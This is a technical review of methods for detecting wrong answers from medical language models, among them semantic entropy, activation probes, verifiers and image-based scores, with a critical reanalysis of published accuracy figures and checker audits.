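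All these methods take a lot of computation because they generate the answer repeatedly. For ten short answers, semantic entropy needs ten extra generations and up to 90 entailment checks, the number required if every answer has a different meaning. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy took about 444 seconds per 100 questions, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity. A hospital could generate the samples in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

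### Two-phase verification

Repeating the whole question shows whether the answer changes, but not which part of the reasoning is unstable. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) proposed a method that tests each statement in the model's explanation. They tried it on two small versions of Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta.

The model first gives an answer and a step-by-step explanation. It then writes a question about each step. In the paper's example, the explanation describes ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, as characteristic of iron overload, and the question asks which condition they typically indicate. The model answers this question twice, once without any context and once with the statement in front of it. A small entailment model checks whether the two answers mean the same. If the model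 says "sideroblastic anaemia" without the statement and "iron overload" with it, the statement counts as inconsistent. The uncertainty score is

number of inconsistent statements / total number of statements

so two inconsistent statements out of five give 0.4.

An earlier method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model answer each question once and then judge whether that answer is consistent with the statement. Wu and colleagues found that "consistent" is an ambiguous instruction, and that an independent answer may add or omit details, which makes it hard to compare with the statement. Answering the same question twice produces two texts that are more similar in form.

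An explanation with five statements requires ten extra answers, plus at least one call to write the questions. The method needs no token probabilities. But because the same model answers both times, it will repeat a false claim that it has learned well, and the claim will count as consistent. And the score applies to the explanation, which can be flawed when the final answer is right, as in the *New England Journal* picture quizzes.

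### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns of internal activity accompany wrong answers. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine. They had the models answer medical questions, labelled the answers correct or hallucinated, and recorded the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression:

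P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the output is high for the answers labelled hallucinated and low for the others. Training was repeated for every layer, and the detector uses the layer that separated the two groups best.

This probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, so it produces its score before the model has written anything. A system could use the score to stop a risky answer in advance. But the score doesn't depend on which answer follows, so if a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D to the sotorasib question, both answers get the same score. Other probes read the activations for the answer itself. In their comparison, Li and colleagues averaged activations over all the answer's tokens by default.

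A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. If the labels come from an exam's answer key, it learns to predict disagreement with that key, including any outdated entries. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes without a key, using labels based on the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers per question. After training, the probe estimates the entropy from a single answer, so repeated sampling is no longer needed. It also shares a weakness of semantic entropy, because if the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the entropy is 0 and the question is labeled safe in the training data.

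Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the activations they had found cause hallucinations. A random set of 500 neurons, the individual units in a layer, predicted hallucinations almost as well as a carefully chosen set, and changing the activity of the chosen neurons did not reliably reduce hallucinations. The activations therefore correlate with wrong answers but may not cause them, and the correlation may not hold in a new setting. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse on types of questions that differed from its training set, so a hospital would need labelled answers from its own model to its own kind of question.

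### Verifiers

The methods described so far compare a model with itself. A verifier compares the model's output with reference text, such as a guideline, a drug database or a patient's record. It splits the answer into separate statements, retrieves relevant passages for each one, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or do neither. Ye and colleagues built a verifier for discharge summaries that uses the patient's record as its reference.

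*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CHECK, whose judge answers two separate questions about each statement: can it be deduced from the database, and can its opposite? If the judge answers "yes" only to the first, the statement counts as a fact and scores 1. If it answers "yes" only to the second, the statement counts as a hallucination and scores 0. Two "yes" answers mean that the database may contradict itself or the judge may have made a mistake. Two "no" answers mean that the statement falls into a coverage gap. The last two results score 0.5.

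Coverage gaps can be common. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues put 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials to Llama 3.3 70B. When the model was given only a trial's title, 29% of its answers fell into a gap, compared with 16% when it was given the full trial record. The researchers suspected that many of the gaps in the title-only answers were hallucinations, while those in the full-record answers were more often true details missing from their database. A "not found" result can therefore mean either that the model invented a fact or that the database is incomplete.

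A "supported" verdict only means that a statement agrees with the reference, which may be wrong or out of date. Retrieval can also return a passage about a different age group or an older version of the drug. Because the verifier checks statements one at a time, an answer can pass even if its conclusion doesn't follow from them, as in Bing's answer about the flu vaccine in August.

Longer answers take more computation to check. With two judgements per statement, as in CHECK, an answer with ten statements needs 20 calls to the judge, one call to split the text, and ten searches. Someone also has to keep the reference text up to date.

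CHECK adds a second detector that doesn't use the database. It is a classifier trained on the token probabilities that several models produce for the same question in different wordings. It flags an answer if these probabilities vary a lot between models and wordings, or if they are spread over many tokens. If the classifier doesn't flag an answer but the database contradicts it, the system sends the answer to a person, since the model may have learned a false fact from its training data. Repeated sampling alone would probably miss such an error. The two detectors are not fully independent, because the classifier was trained on labels that the database check produced.

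### A second model as judge

A simpler method is to give the question and the answer to another language model and ask it whether the answer is right. This takes one extra call and no access to the first model's internals. The second model can return a verdict or a score, and it can comment on the reasoning and on individual facts.

A judge gives a more reliable verdict when it also receives a reference. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in their comparison as correct, hallucinated or an admission of not knowing. The model had a list of acceptable answers, so it mostly had to decide whether two texts agreed. In routine use the judge has no such list and must rely on what it learned in training, so it measures whether one model's output fits another model's knowledge. If both learned from the same outdated web pages, the judge will label the other model's mistake as correct.

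Detectors can also ask several models the same question and flag answers on which the models disagree. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method depends on the quality and diversity of the models. Two versions of the same model add little information, and a weak second model will disagree with many right answers.

Researchers also use judges to grade answers when they test other detectors, which affects how far readers can trust the published results. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which sentence-length answers were correct, after checking a sample of its decisions against human ones. When a judge marks a correct answer wrong, a detector that rightly left it unflagged appears to have missed an error.

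### Comparing answers with and without a clear picture

Semantic entropy can fail on medical images because a model may base its answer on the question alone, as in the *Mirage* experiments. If a model answers "pneumonia" to every question about a cough, ten sampled answers will all agree and the entropy will be 0, whatever the X-ray shows.

Liao and colleagues sample several answers from the model while making small changes to the image, such as slight rotations or differences in brightness, that leave the medical content intact. They group the answers by meaning and calculate each group's share. They then do the same with a version of the image degraded with noise. The method contrasts the two sets of shares to try to reduce the weight of meanings that the model tends to give even without a clear image, then calculates the entropy of the result. For a full radiology report, it first splits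 the text into claims, writes a question for each one and applies the procedure to each claim.

With ten samples for each version, this takes 20 generations per answer. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, propose a cheaper method called CEBaG. The model writes one answer. It then processes the finished answer twice more, once with the image and once without, and records the probability of every token each time. These two scoring passes are much cheaper than writing new answers. The score is

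CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G|/L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities with the image as input, so it is high when the model assigns high probabilities to some tokens and low ones to others. G is the log-probability of the whole answer with the image minus its log-probability without it, and L is the number of tokens.

In a made-up example, an answer has four tokens. With the image, three tokens have a probability of 0.9, and the token that names the disease has 0.3. Without the image, the disease token's probability drops to 0.1 and the others stay the same. The standard deviation σ of the log-probabilities with the image is about 0.48, and G is ln 0.3 − ln 0.1, or about 1.10. The score is 0.48 × (1 + 1.10/4), or about 0.61.

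The formula treats an answer as more suspect when the image strongly influences it. In the example, the image made the diagnosis three times as likely, and this raised the score from 0.48 to 0.61. Asadi and colleagues reason that if the probabilities are still uneven after the image shifts them, the image has not resolved the model's uncertainty. However, the formula can miss cases where the image has no effect on the model's output. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9 both with and without the image, σ and G are both 0, and so is the score. Most of the signal comes from σ, which by itself separated wrong from right answers almost as well as the full formula did in Asadi and colleagues' tests on four small medical models.

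### What each family needs and looks for

The call counts in the table are per answer. They exclude the call that produced the answer and short entailment checks by a small model.

| Family | Access needed | Extra model calls | Kind of error it is built to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and perplexity | Token probabilities | None | Answers in wording that the model found unlikely |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None in the same reply, or 1 | Answers that the model rates as doubtful when asked |
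| Semantic entropy | Text only for the discrete version; token probabilities for the standard one | About 10 for a short answer; about 140 for a paragraph with seven claims | Answers whose meaning changes between attempts |
| Two-phase verification | Text only | 2 per statement, plus at least 1 to write the questions | Statements that the model doesn't reproduce independently |
| Probe | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | None after training | Errors that resemble those in the training set |
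| Verifier | Text and an up-to-date reference | About 2 per statement, plus 1 to split the text | Statements that the reference contradicts or doesn't support |
| Second model as judge | Text only | 1 or more | Errors that the other model can recognise |
| Intact and distorted images | Image, text and token probabilities | About 20 | Answers that rest on the question more than on the picture |
| CEBaG | Token probabilities with and without the image | 2 scoring passes | Answers with uneven token probabilities, especially if the image shifts them |

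## How well does a model's own uncertainty predict a wrong medical answer?

Token probabilities, stated confidence, semantic entropy and probes estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. On written medical questions, semantic entropy usually separates wrong answers from right ones better than signals that take less compute, with an AUROC mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. It does worse on questions about medical images. Some of the highest published figures, including an AUROC of 0.97, depend heavily on how the researchers marked the answers or which questions they pooled.

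### Exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology

Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o had probably not seen them in training. The researchers removed the answer options and had the model answer each question ten times at a temperature of 1. The journal version covers 1,670 questions. The preprint gives 1,644, but its subtotals (1,080 knowledge and 590 reasoning questions) add up to 1,670. The main results are the same in both.

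GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly. The AUROC was 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for perplexity. At a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated answers more alike, the AUROC for semantic entropy fell to 0.71.

Results varied with answer length. When GPT-4o's answers had fewer than 15 characters, 88% were correct and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. For answers of more than 60 characters, accuracy was 36% and the AUROC was 0.73. The AUROC for the short answers is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.00.

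The marking rules probably raised semantic entropy's AUROC. GPT-4o itself marked the answers, accepting one only if it and the answer key entailed each other. For semantic entropy, the researchers marked an answer from the largest group of answers with the same meaning, and counted the question as wrong if two or more groups tied for largest. When all ten answers differ in meaning, the entropy is at its maximum and the ten groups tie, so the question counts as wrong even if one of the answers is correct. For perplexity, the researchers marked the answer with the lowest perplexity among the ten, so the two AUROCs don't describe quite the same set of answers.

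The researchers also tried stricter and looser rules for when the largest group counted as right. Changing the rule changed GPT-4o's accuracy but did not significantly change the AUROC.

### The 0.97 on expert-checked questions

Three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology checked a random sample of 105 questions. When their judgements replaced GPT-4o's marking, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for semantic entropy and was 0.57 for perplexity. Penny-Dimri and colleagues concluded that automatic marking had underestimated the performance of semantic entropy.

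The preprint gives the percentage of right answers for each number of groups. These percentages fit only certain whole numbers of questions, so readers can work out most of the counts behind them, assuming the published rows cover all 105 questions.

| Groups of meaning | Questions | Largest group right | Lowest-perplexity answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 (90%) | 12 (57%) |
| 2 | 19 | 2 (11%) | 7 (37%) |
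| 3 to 8 | 65 | 1 (2%) | About 19 (29%) |
| Total | 105 | 22 (21%) | About 38 (36%) |

The 0.97 is high because, as the "largest group" column shows, only 3 of the 84 questions with more than one group counted as right. When the ten answers disagreed, the question was almost always marked wrong. The number of groups alone, without any entropy calculation, gives an AUROC of about 0.95 on these counts.

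But the same specialists accepted far more of the lowest-perplexity answers. On the 65 questions with three or more groups, they accepted the lowest-perplexity answer about 19 times and the answer from the largest group only once. GPT-4o had therefore produced a correct answer to many of the questions it was counted as getting wrong. If the lowest-perplexity answer is marked instead, the number of groups predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

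Faulty grouping may explain part of this difference. The specialists judged whether each group had one consistent meaning and whether that meaning matched the key. The software had grouped the answers correctly for only 30% of the questions, and a group that mixes right and wrong answers may not match the key. A question could therefore be marked wrong because of a grouping failure or a tie, even if GPT-4o had mostly answered it correctly. The specialists could also accept a lowest-perplexity answer that was correct but differed from the key.

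The first row of the table shows the problem most clearly. If all ten answers to a question mean the same thing, they must all be right or all be wrong. Yet 19 of 21 answers were right by one method of using the specialists' judgements, and only 12 by the other. The confidence interval around the 0.97 (0.91 to 1.00) allows for the small sample but not for this inconsistency. The AUROC of 0.76 from the full set is a safer estimate, though the tie rule may have raised it too.

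### How marking can inflate an AUROC

Testing a detector requires a second procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. If answer length or another irrelevant factor affects both the detector and the marking, they will agree more often and the AUROC will rise, even if the detector is no better at finding errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured this effect on general-knowledge questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Many detector studies count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the answer shares with the reference answer. In a made-up medical example, the reference answer is "appendicitis" and the model writes "The most likely diagnosis is appendicitis". Only one of its six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is instead "bacterial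 meningitis" and the model writes "viral meningitis", the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as right.

ROUGE-L penalises long answers in particular. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. A detector that tends to give long answers high scores will therefore appear to find errors. When GPT-4o-mini replaced ROUGE-L as the marker, the AUROC for Mistral on one set of questions fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for perplexity and from 0.84 to 0.73 for semantic entropy. Some scores for Llama rose.

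GPT-4o-mini was much better than ROUGE-L at marking answers. On 200 answers that people also marked, its agreement with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two automatic markers disagreed.

Even with the better marker, wrong answers tended to be longer. In tests where the models first saw five example answers, the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the figures were 0.72 and 0.77. Length is a useful baseline, and a detector that needs more computation should at least beat it. The same could apply to the Oxford exam study, where GPT-4o's long answers were wrong far more often than its short ones.

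Using a language model to mark answers can create another link between the uncertainty score and the marking. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o judged both which answers meant the same thing and whether an answer matched the key. If it failed to recognise a paraphrase, it could split one meaning into two groups, raising the entropy, and then mark a correct answer as wrong. Together, these mistakes raise the AUROC. Having people mark the answers, or comparing multiple-choice letters with the key, avoids this particular problem.

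### Filtering questions about medical images

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about medical images and had people mark the answers. Of the questions, 500 came from a public test set and were split equally between the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 were about diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1. The filter rejected a question if the entropy of these answers exceeded a threshold.

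Each model also gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1. A medical student graded this answer and passed uncertain cases to two senior radiologists. The accuracy figures before and after filtering are both for these low-temperature answers, so subtracting one from the other gives the number of right and wrong answers among the rejected questions.

Wienholt and colleagues used a main threshold of 0.3, calculated with base-10 logarithms. This is equivalent to 0.69 with the natural logarithms used in the sotorasib example, and corresponds to an almost even split between two meanings. If nine of the 15 answers have one meaning and six have another, the entropy is 0.29 and the question passes the filter. If the split is eight to seven, the entropy is just over 0.30 and the filter rejects the question.

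| | GPT-4o, threshold 0.3 | GPT-4.1, threshold 0.3 | GPT-4o, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions rejected | 372 | 207 | 207 |
| Wrong answers among them (positive predictive value) | 262 (70%) | 161 (78%) | 171 (83%) |
| Share of all wrong answers caught (sensitivity) | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected | 110 of 365 | 46 of 387 | 36 of 365 |
| Wrong answers among those that passed | 79 of 334 (24%) | 158 of 499 (32%) | 170 of 499 (34%) |

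The table corrects two apparent misprints. The abstract gives GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering as 63.8%, but the results for the two question sets add up to 341 right answers out of 499, or 68.3%. That also matches the reported gain of 13.5 points over the original 54.8%. If the 63.8% figure were right, the filter would have caught only 43% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers, and 67% of the rejected answers would have been wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy at the 0.6 threshold should be 65.9%, not 62.9% as printed.

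At a threshold of 0.3, the filter caught a much smaller share of wrong answers from GPT-4.1 than from GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so fewer of its questions crossed the threshold. When the filter rejected 207 questions from each model, which took a threshold of 0.6 for GPT-4o, it caught half of each model's wrong answers. Entropy therefore did not rank GPT-4.1's answers much worse. But a hospital that kept its old threshold after switching models could let through many more errors without noticing.

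#### Easy and hard questions

The results by question type don't fully support Wienholt and colleagues' conclusion that the filter "enables reliable hallucination detection". GPT-4o did well on questions about the type of scan, the plane and the organ, but got 74% of the 331 questions about abnormalities and diagnoses wrong. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter rejected its answers to 291 of those 331 questions. Of the rejected answers, 76% were wrong, hardly more than the 74% for all 331.

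For GPT-4o, simply rejecting every abnormality and diagnosis question and accepting all others would have worked almost as well as the uncertainty filter. This rule would have caught 72% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it rejected would have been wrong. The filter caught 77% of the wrong answers, and 70% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Much of the filter's success came from rejecting hard types of question, which a radiologist could identify from the wording.

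Entropy did help identify wrong answers among the easier questions. Of the answers that the entropy filter rejected, 49% were wrong, compared with 26% of all answers to those questions, but the filter caught only 40 of the 97 errors.

The results for GPT-4.1 were also uneven. On abnormality questions, 86% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 87% of all answers, so rejection did not help identify wrong answers. The filter did better on the 206 diagnostic cases, where 83% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 66% of all answers. However, 69 of the 126 diagnoses that passed were still wrong.

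### Diagnosis, treatment and medical specialty

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built on an earlier comparison of confidence measures for open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, in which physicians marked answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Agreement between 15 repeated answers generally predicted errors better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. The best measure of agreement for GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.77 and 0.56. For Llama 3, the AUROC was higher for treatment (0.75) than for diagnosis (0.68). These figures are slightly high because each is the best of several variants.

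Wrong answers may be harder to predict on treatment questions, because a patient can have several acceptable options while the answer key lists only one as best. A model that alternates between two reasonable drugs looks uncertain, even if a doctor would accept either. If it picks the second-best drug every time, it looks confident but is still marked wrong.

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models and three from OpenAI on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. They shuffled the options before each answer. They grouped the answers by the option chosen, so they didn't need a model to judge which phrasings had the same meaning. With ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, the AUROC of semantic entropy for the open models ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which reasons at length before it answers.

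For GPT-4.1, the AUROC varied by specialty:

| Specialty | GPT-4.1 accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 90% | 0.84 |
| Infectious diseases | 89% | 0.76 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

The 0.75 for obstetrics and gynaecology is close to GPT-4o's 0.76 in the Oxford study, although GPT-4.1 answered 90% of its questions correctly and GPT-4o only half. The questions and formats differed, so the match may be partly luck. Cardiology and obstetrics, like the other common specialties, had only 145 questions each. At 90% accuracy, about 15 of those answers would be wrong, which is too few to show that entropy works better in cardiology.

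In speech and language pathology, the models' uncertainty predicted wrong answers no better than guessing. Every model, whatever its size, had an accuracy close to the 25% expected from random choices. A fault in the questions or the answer key could explain such uniform results. If the key is wrong, no detector can predict which answers will be marked wrong.

A more accurate model's uncertainty wasn't always a better predictor of its errors. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, answered only 42% of the questions correctly, but its semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87. One likely reason is that a weak model's errors are often guesses, which vary from one attempt to the next. A stronger model makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of its errors may be answers that it gives consistently. Although the small model's entropy ranked its answers well, the model was also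 among the worst calibrated, so the entropy gave a poor estimate of the actual chance of error.

### Signs of doubt in written reasoning

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write before the final answer provide another signal. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in this reasoning. They fitted a regression on 40% of the medical questions to predict from these three counts whether the answer was right, and tested it on the rest.

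| Signal | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Three counts from the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.74 |

These AUROCs are for the six common specialties. The counts require only one answer, so they take far less compute than semantic entropy, but fitting the regression requires answers already marked right or wrong. For both models, longer reasoning went with more errors. "Wait" was associated with wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1-70B but slightly with right ones for s1.1-32B, perhaps because some models use the word when they correct a mistake. A regression fitted to one model may therefore mislead on another. The method also needs the full reasoning, which OpenAI didn't provide for the models in the study.

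### Token probabilities and self-assessment

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on trivia, biomedical research questions and medical exam questions, all in open-ended form. The table gives the average AUROC across the four open models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Signal | Trivia | Biomedical research | Medical exams |
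|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Semantic entropy performed best on each set, but only slightly better than the probe. Both did worse on medical exams than on trivia, so a detector's results on general knowledge are likely to overstate its value in medicine. The models answered only 17 to 23% of the exam questions correctly, and the drop in detection performance may be smaller for a model that knows more medicine. On both trivia and medical exams, combining entropy with the probe improved the ranking for two models and worsened it for the other two, so the averages hardly changed.

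Stated confidence poorly predicted wrong answers in the earlier comparison on diagnosis and treatment. The models consistently overestimated their chance of being right, although GPT-4 and Llama 3 were better than their predecessors at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers.

Asking a model whether its own answer is true can work better than asking it to rate its confidence as a number. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared this method, P(True), with semantic entropy on biomedical questions answered by Google's open model Gemma 7B. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy had 0.84. On a set of arithmetic problems, semantic entropy also scored 0.84, but P(True) scored only 0.57, so the usefulness of P(True) depends heavily on the type of question.

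### Probes on medical models

Vankadaru and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for probes on three medical models and the general model Llama 3.1 8B. These figures combine questions from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of MedQA questions wrong, but only 5% of those in an automatically generated set based on research abstracts.

A probe can exploit this difference without detecting a single error. If it recognises that a question is in the style of MedQA and gives all such questions a high score, it will rank most wrong answers above most right ones. The published error counts make it possible to calculate the AUROC of a score based only on which dataset a question came from:

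| Model | Reported probe | Dataset alone | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question came from predicts wrong answers almost as well as the probe does. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested a probe on MedQA alone, it did little better than guessing for these two models. The Llama probe performed much better, so activations can contain useful information about errors within a single type of question.

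Most of the medical models' probes also failed to generalize to similar questions. MedQA and another dataset, MedMCQA, contain multiple-choice questions from medical exams. When tested on MedQA, probes trained on MedMCQA scored 0.61 for BioMistral, 0.51 for Meditron and 0.49 for PMC-LLaMA, compared with 0.76 for Llama.

Even Llama's probe produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers in the combined data, 47% of the flagged answers were wrong, more than double the overall error rate of 21%, but the other 53% were correct.

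On the same combined data, token probabilities predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama but only 0.27 for PMC-LLaMA. PMC-LLaMA's wrong answers usually had higher token probabilities than its right ones, so using low probability as a warning sign would have tended to flag right answers before wrong ones.

### Detectors for image questions

Asadi and colleagues tested CEBaG, their method based on token probabilities with and without the image, on four medical models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of radiology and pathology questions and also analysed the open-ended questions in one set separately, which gave 16 combinations of model and question set.

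| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| CEBaG | 0.68 |
| Variation in token probabilities alone (σ) | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy with clear and degraded images | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Average token probability | 0.51 |

CEBaG came first in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.82. Ordinary semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing, possibly because these small models often repeat an answer based on the wording of the question.

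The grading makes these results hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues used GREEN, an automatic grader designed for radiology reports, and counted any answer with less than a perfect score as a hallucination. They found that CEBaG's performance stayed stable at more lenient cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.8, but changing the cut-off doesn't correct for features that affect the grader's scores at every level.

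CEBaG's results may depend partly on answer length. A one-token answer has a σ of 0, and therefore a CEBaG score of 0, whether it is right or wrong. If GREEN gives perfect scores mainly to short answers, CEBaG could do well partly by separating short answers from long ones. There is some reason to suspect this, because average token probability had an AUROC of 0.31 for one model's answers to pathology questions, meaning that the answers marked as hallucinations usually had the higher average probability. This could happen if those answers were longer, since long answers contain many predictable words. Comparing CEBaG with answer length alone, and having pathologists grade a sample of the answers, would show how much of CEBaG's advantage comes from detecting errors.

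## When a checker flags a statement, how often is it really wrong?

A verifier compares each statement in an answer with a reference text. When it flags a statement, it usually also identifies a passage that conflicts with the statement. A person can read both and decide whether the flag is right, but researchers seldom do this for every flag. They usually count each flagged statement as a hallucination and each accepted one as correct, which assumes the verifier is never wrong.

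### An audit of 606 flags

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked every flag by hand. They prepared 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines from 2021 to 2025. One hundred questions described a patient from a published case report, and 60 asked for facts. GPT-5.4 was told not to hedge and answered from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into statements, compared each statement with five guideline passages and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. Only "refuted" counted as a flag. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged statements, in up to three rounds.

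The researchers ran the whole procedure three times. In each run they checked the answers with four ways of searching the guidelines, which gave 1,920 checked answers. The first round of checks produced 606 flags.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The statement contradicts the guideline (a hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
| The checker made a mistake | 235 | 39% |
| The statement is right according to another source | 50 | 8% |
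| The statement follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four search methods. The best method searched only the guideline section that the question came from, but a hospital's system would have to identify that section itself.

Many of the 606 flags are repeats, where the same statement was flagged in several runs or with several search methods. The flags cover 160 different statements, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations. Repeated flags were more reliable. Of the statements flagged with all four search methods, 56% were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one.

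Most of the 59 errors were close to the correct statement. In 25, the model gave a wrong number, such as a shifted cut-off, and in 14 it changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended". The model cited the guideline for something it doesn't contain in only 6 cases.

The 47% precision depends on the auditors' labels. A practising internist confirmed the hallucinations, but the paper describes no such confirmation for the 235 checker mistakes. GPT-5.4, used as a second checker on the same flags, also refuted 113 of those 235 statements. If all 113 were real errors, precision would be 66%. The 37 version mismatches are debatable too, since a doctor who needs the current guideline would probably want to know that an answer follows an old one.

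### What the checker missed

A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, depending on the search method, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These percentages are the checker's recall, or sensitivity. The checker had flagged all 59 at some point in the experiment, so the total excludes any errors it never flagged. If there were such errors, true recall is lower.

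The gap between one run and three also has two possible causes. The checker may have missed an error in one run that it caught in another, or the error may have been absent from one run's answer, since each run seems to have started with new answers from GPT-5.4. If the answers differed, running the system three times would reveal more of the mistakes GPT-5.4 is prone to, but wouldn't necessarily find more of the mistakes in the one answer a doctor is reading.

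To estimate how many errors passed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted statements without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra statements that the second checker had disputed. After correcting for that, Masimov and colleagues put the miss rate at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 452 of the 14,274 accepted statements. Combining this estimate with the audit gives an approximate table for the first round of checks:

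| | False statements | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | About 452 | About 13,822 | 14,274 |
| Total | About 736 | About 14,144 | 14,880 |

On these figures, the checker caught about 39% of the false statements. The confidence interval for the miss rate allows anything from 23% to 75%. The internist's sample included only statements labelled "supported", so the error rate among "unverifiable" statements, which the checker also let through, is unknown.

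All five errors the internist found were small deviations. For instance, two answers gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of fast heart rhythm, as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

The second checker agreed with the first on 74% of 906 verdicts, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (kappa = 0.505). Two thirds of those verdicts were flags, so agreement would probably differ in routine use, where flags are rare. The second checker confirmed 234 of the 284 hallucinations that the first had flagged, and 149 of the other 322 flags. Requiring both checkers to refute a statement would therefore have raised precision from 47% to 61% but missed 50 hallucinations. Accepted statements were also wrong more often when the second checker disputed them. The internist found errors in 3 of the 11 it disputed and in 2 of the 89 it didn't.

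### How imprecise flags can still remove errors

The checker's precision was 47%, meaning that 284 of the 606 statements it flagged were false. Only about 5% of all the statements were false, so a flag raised the chance of an error roughly ninefold. A doctor would have to read about 5,700 statements picked at random to find as many errors as in the 606 flagged ones. The checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of the true statements, but there were about 19 true statements for every false one, so it still produced more false alarms than correct flags.

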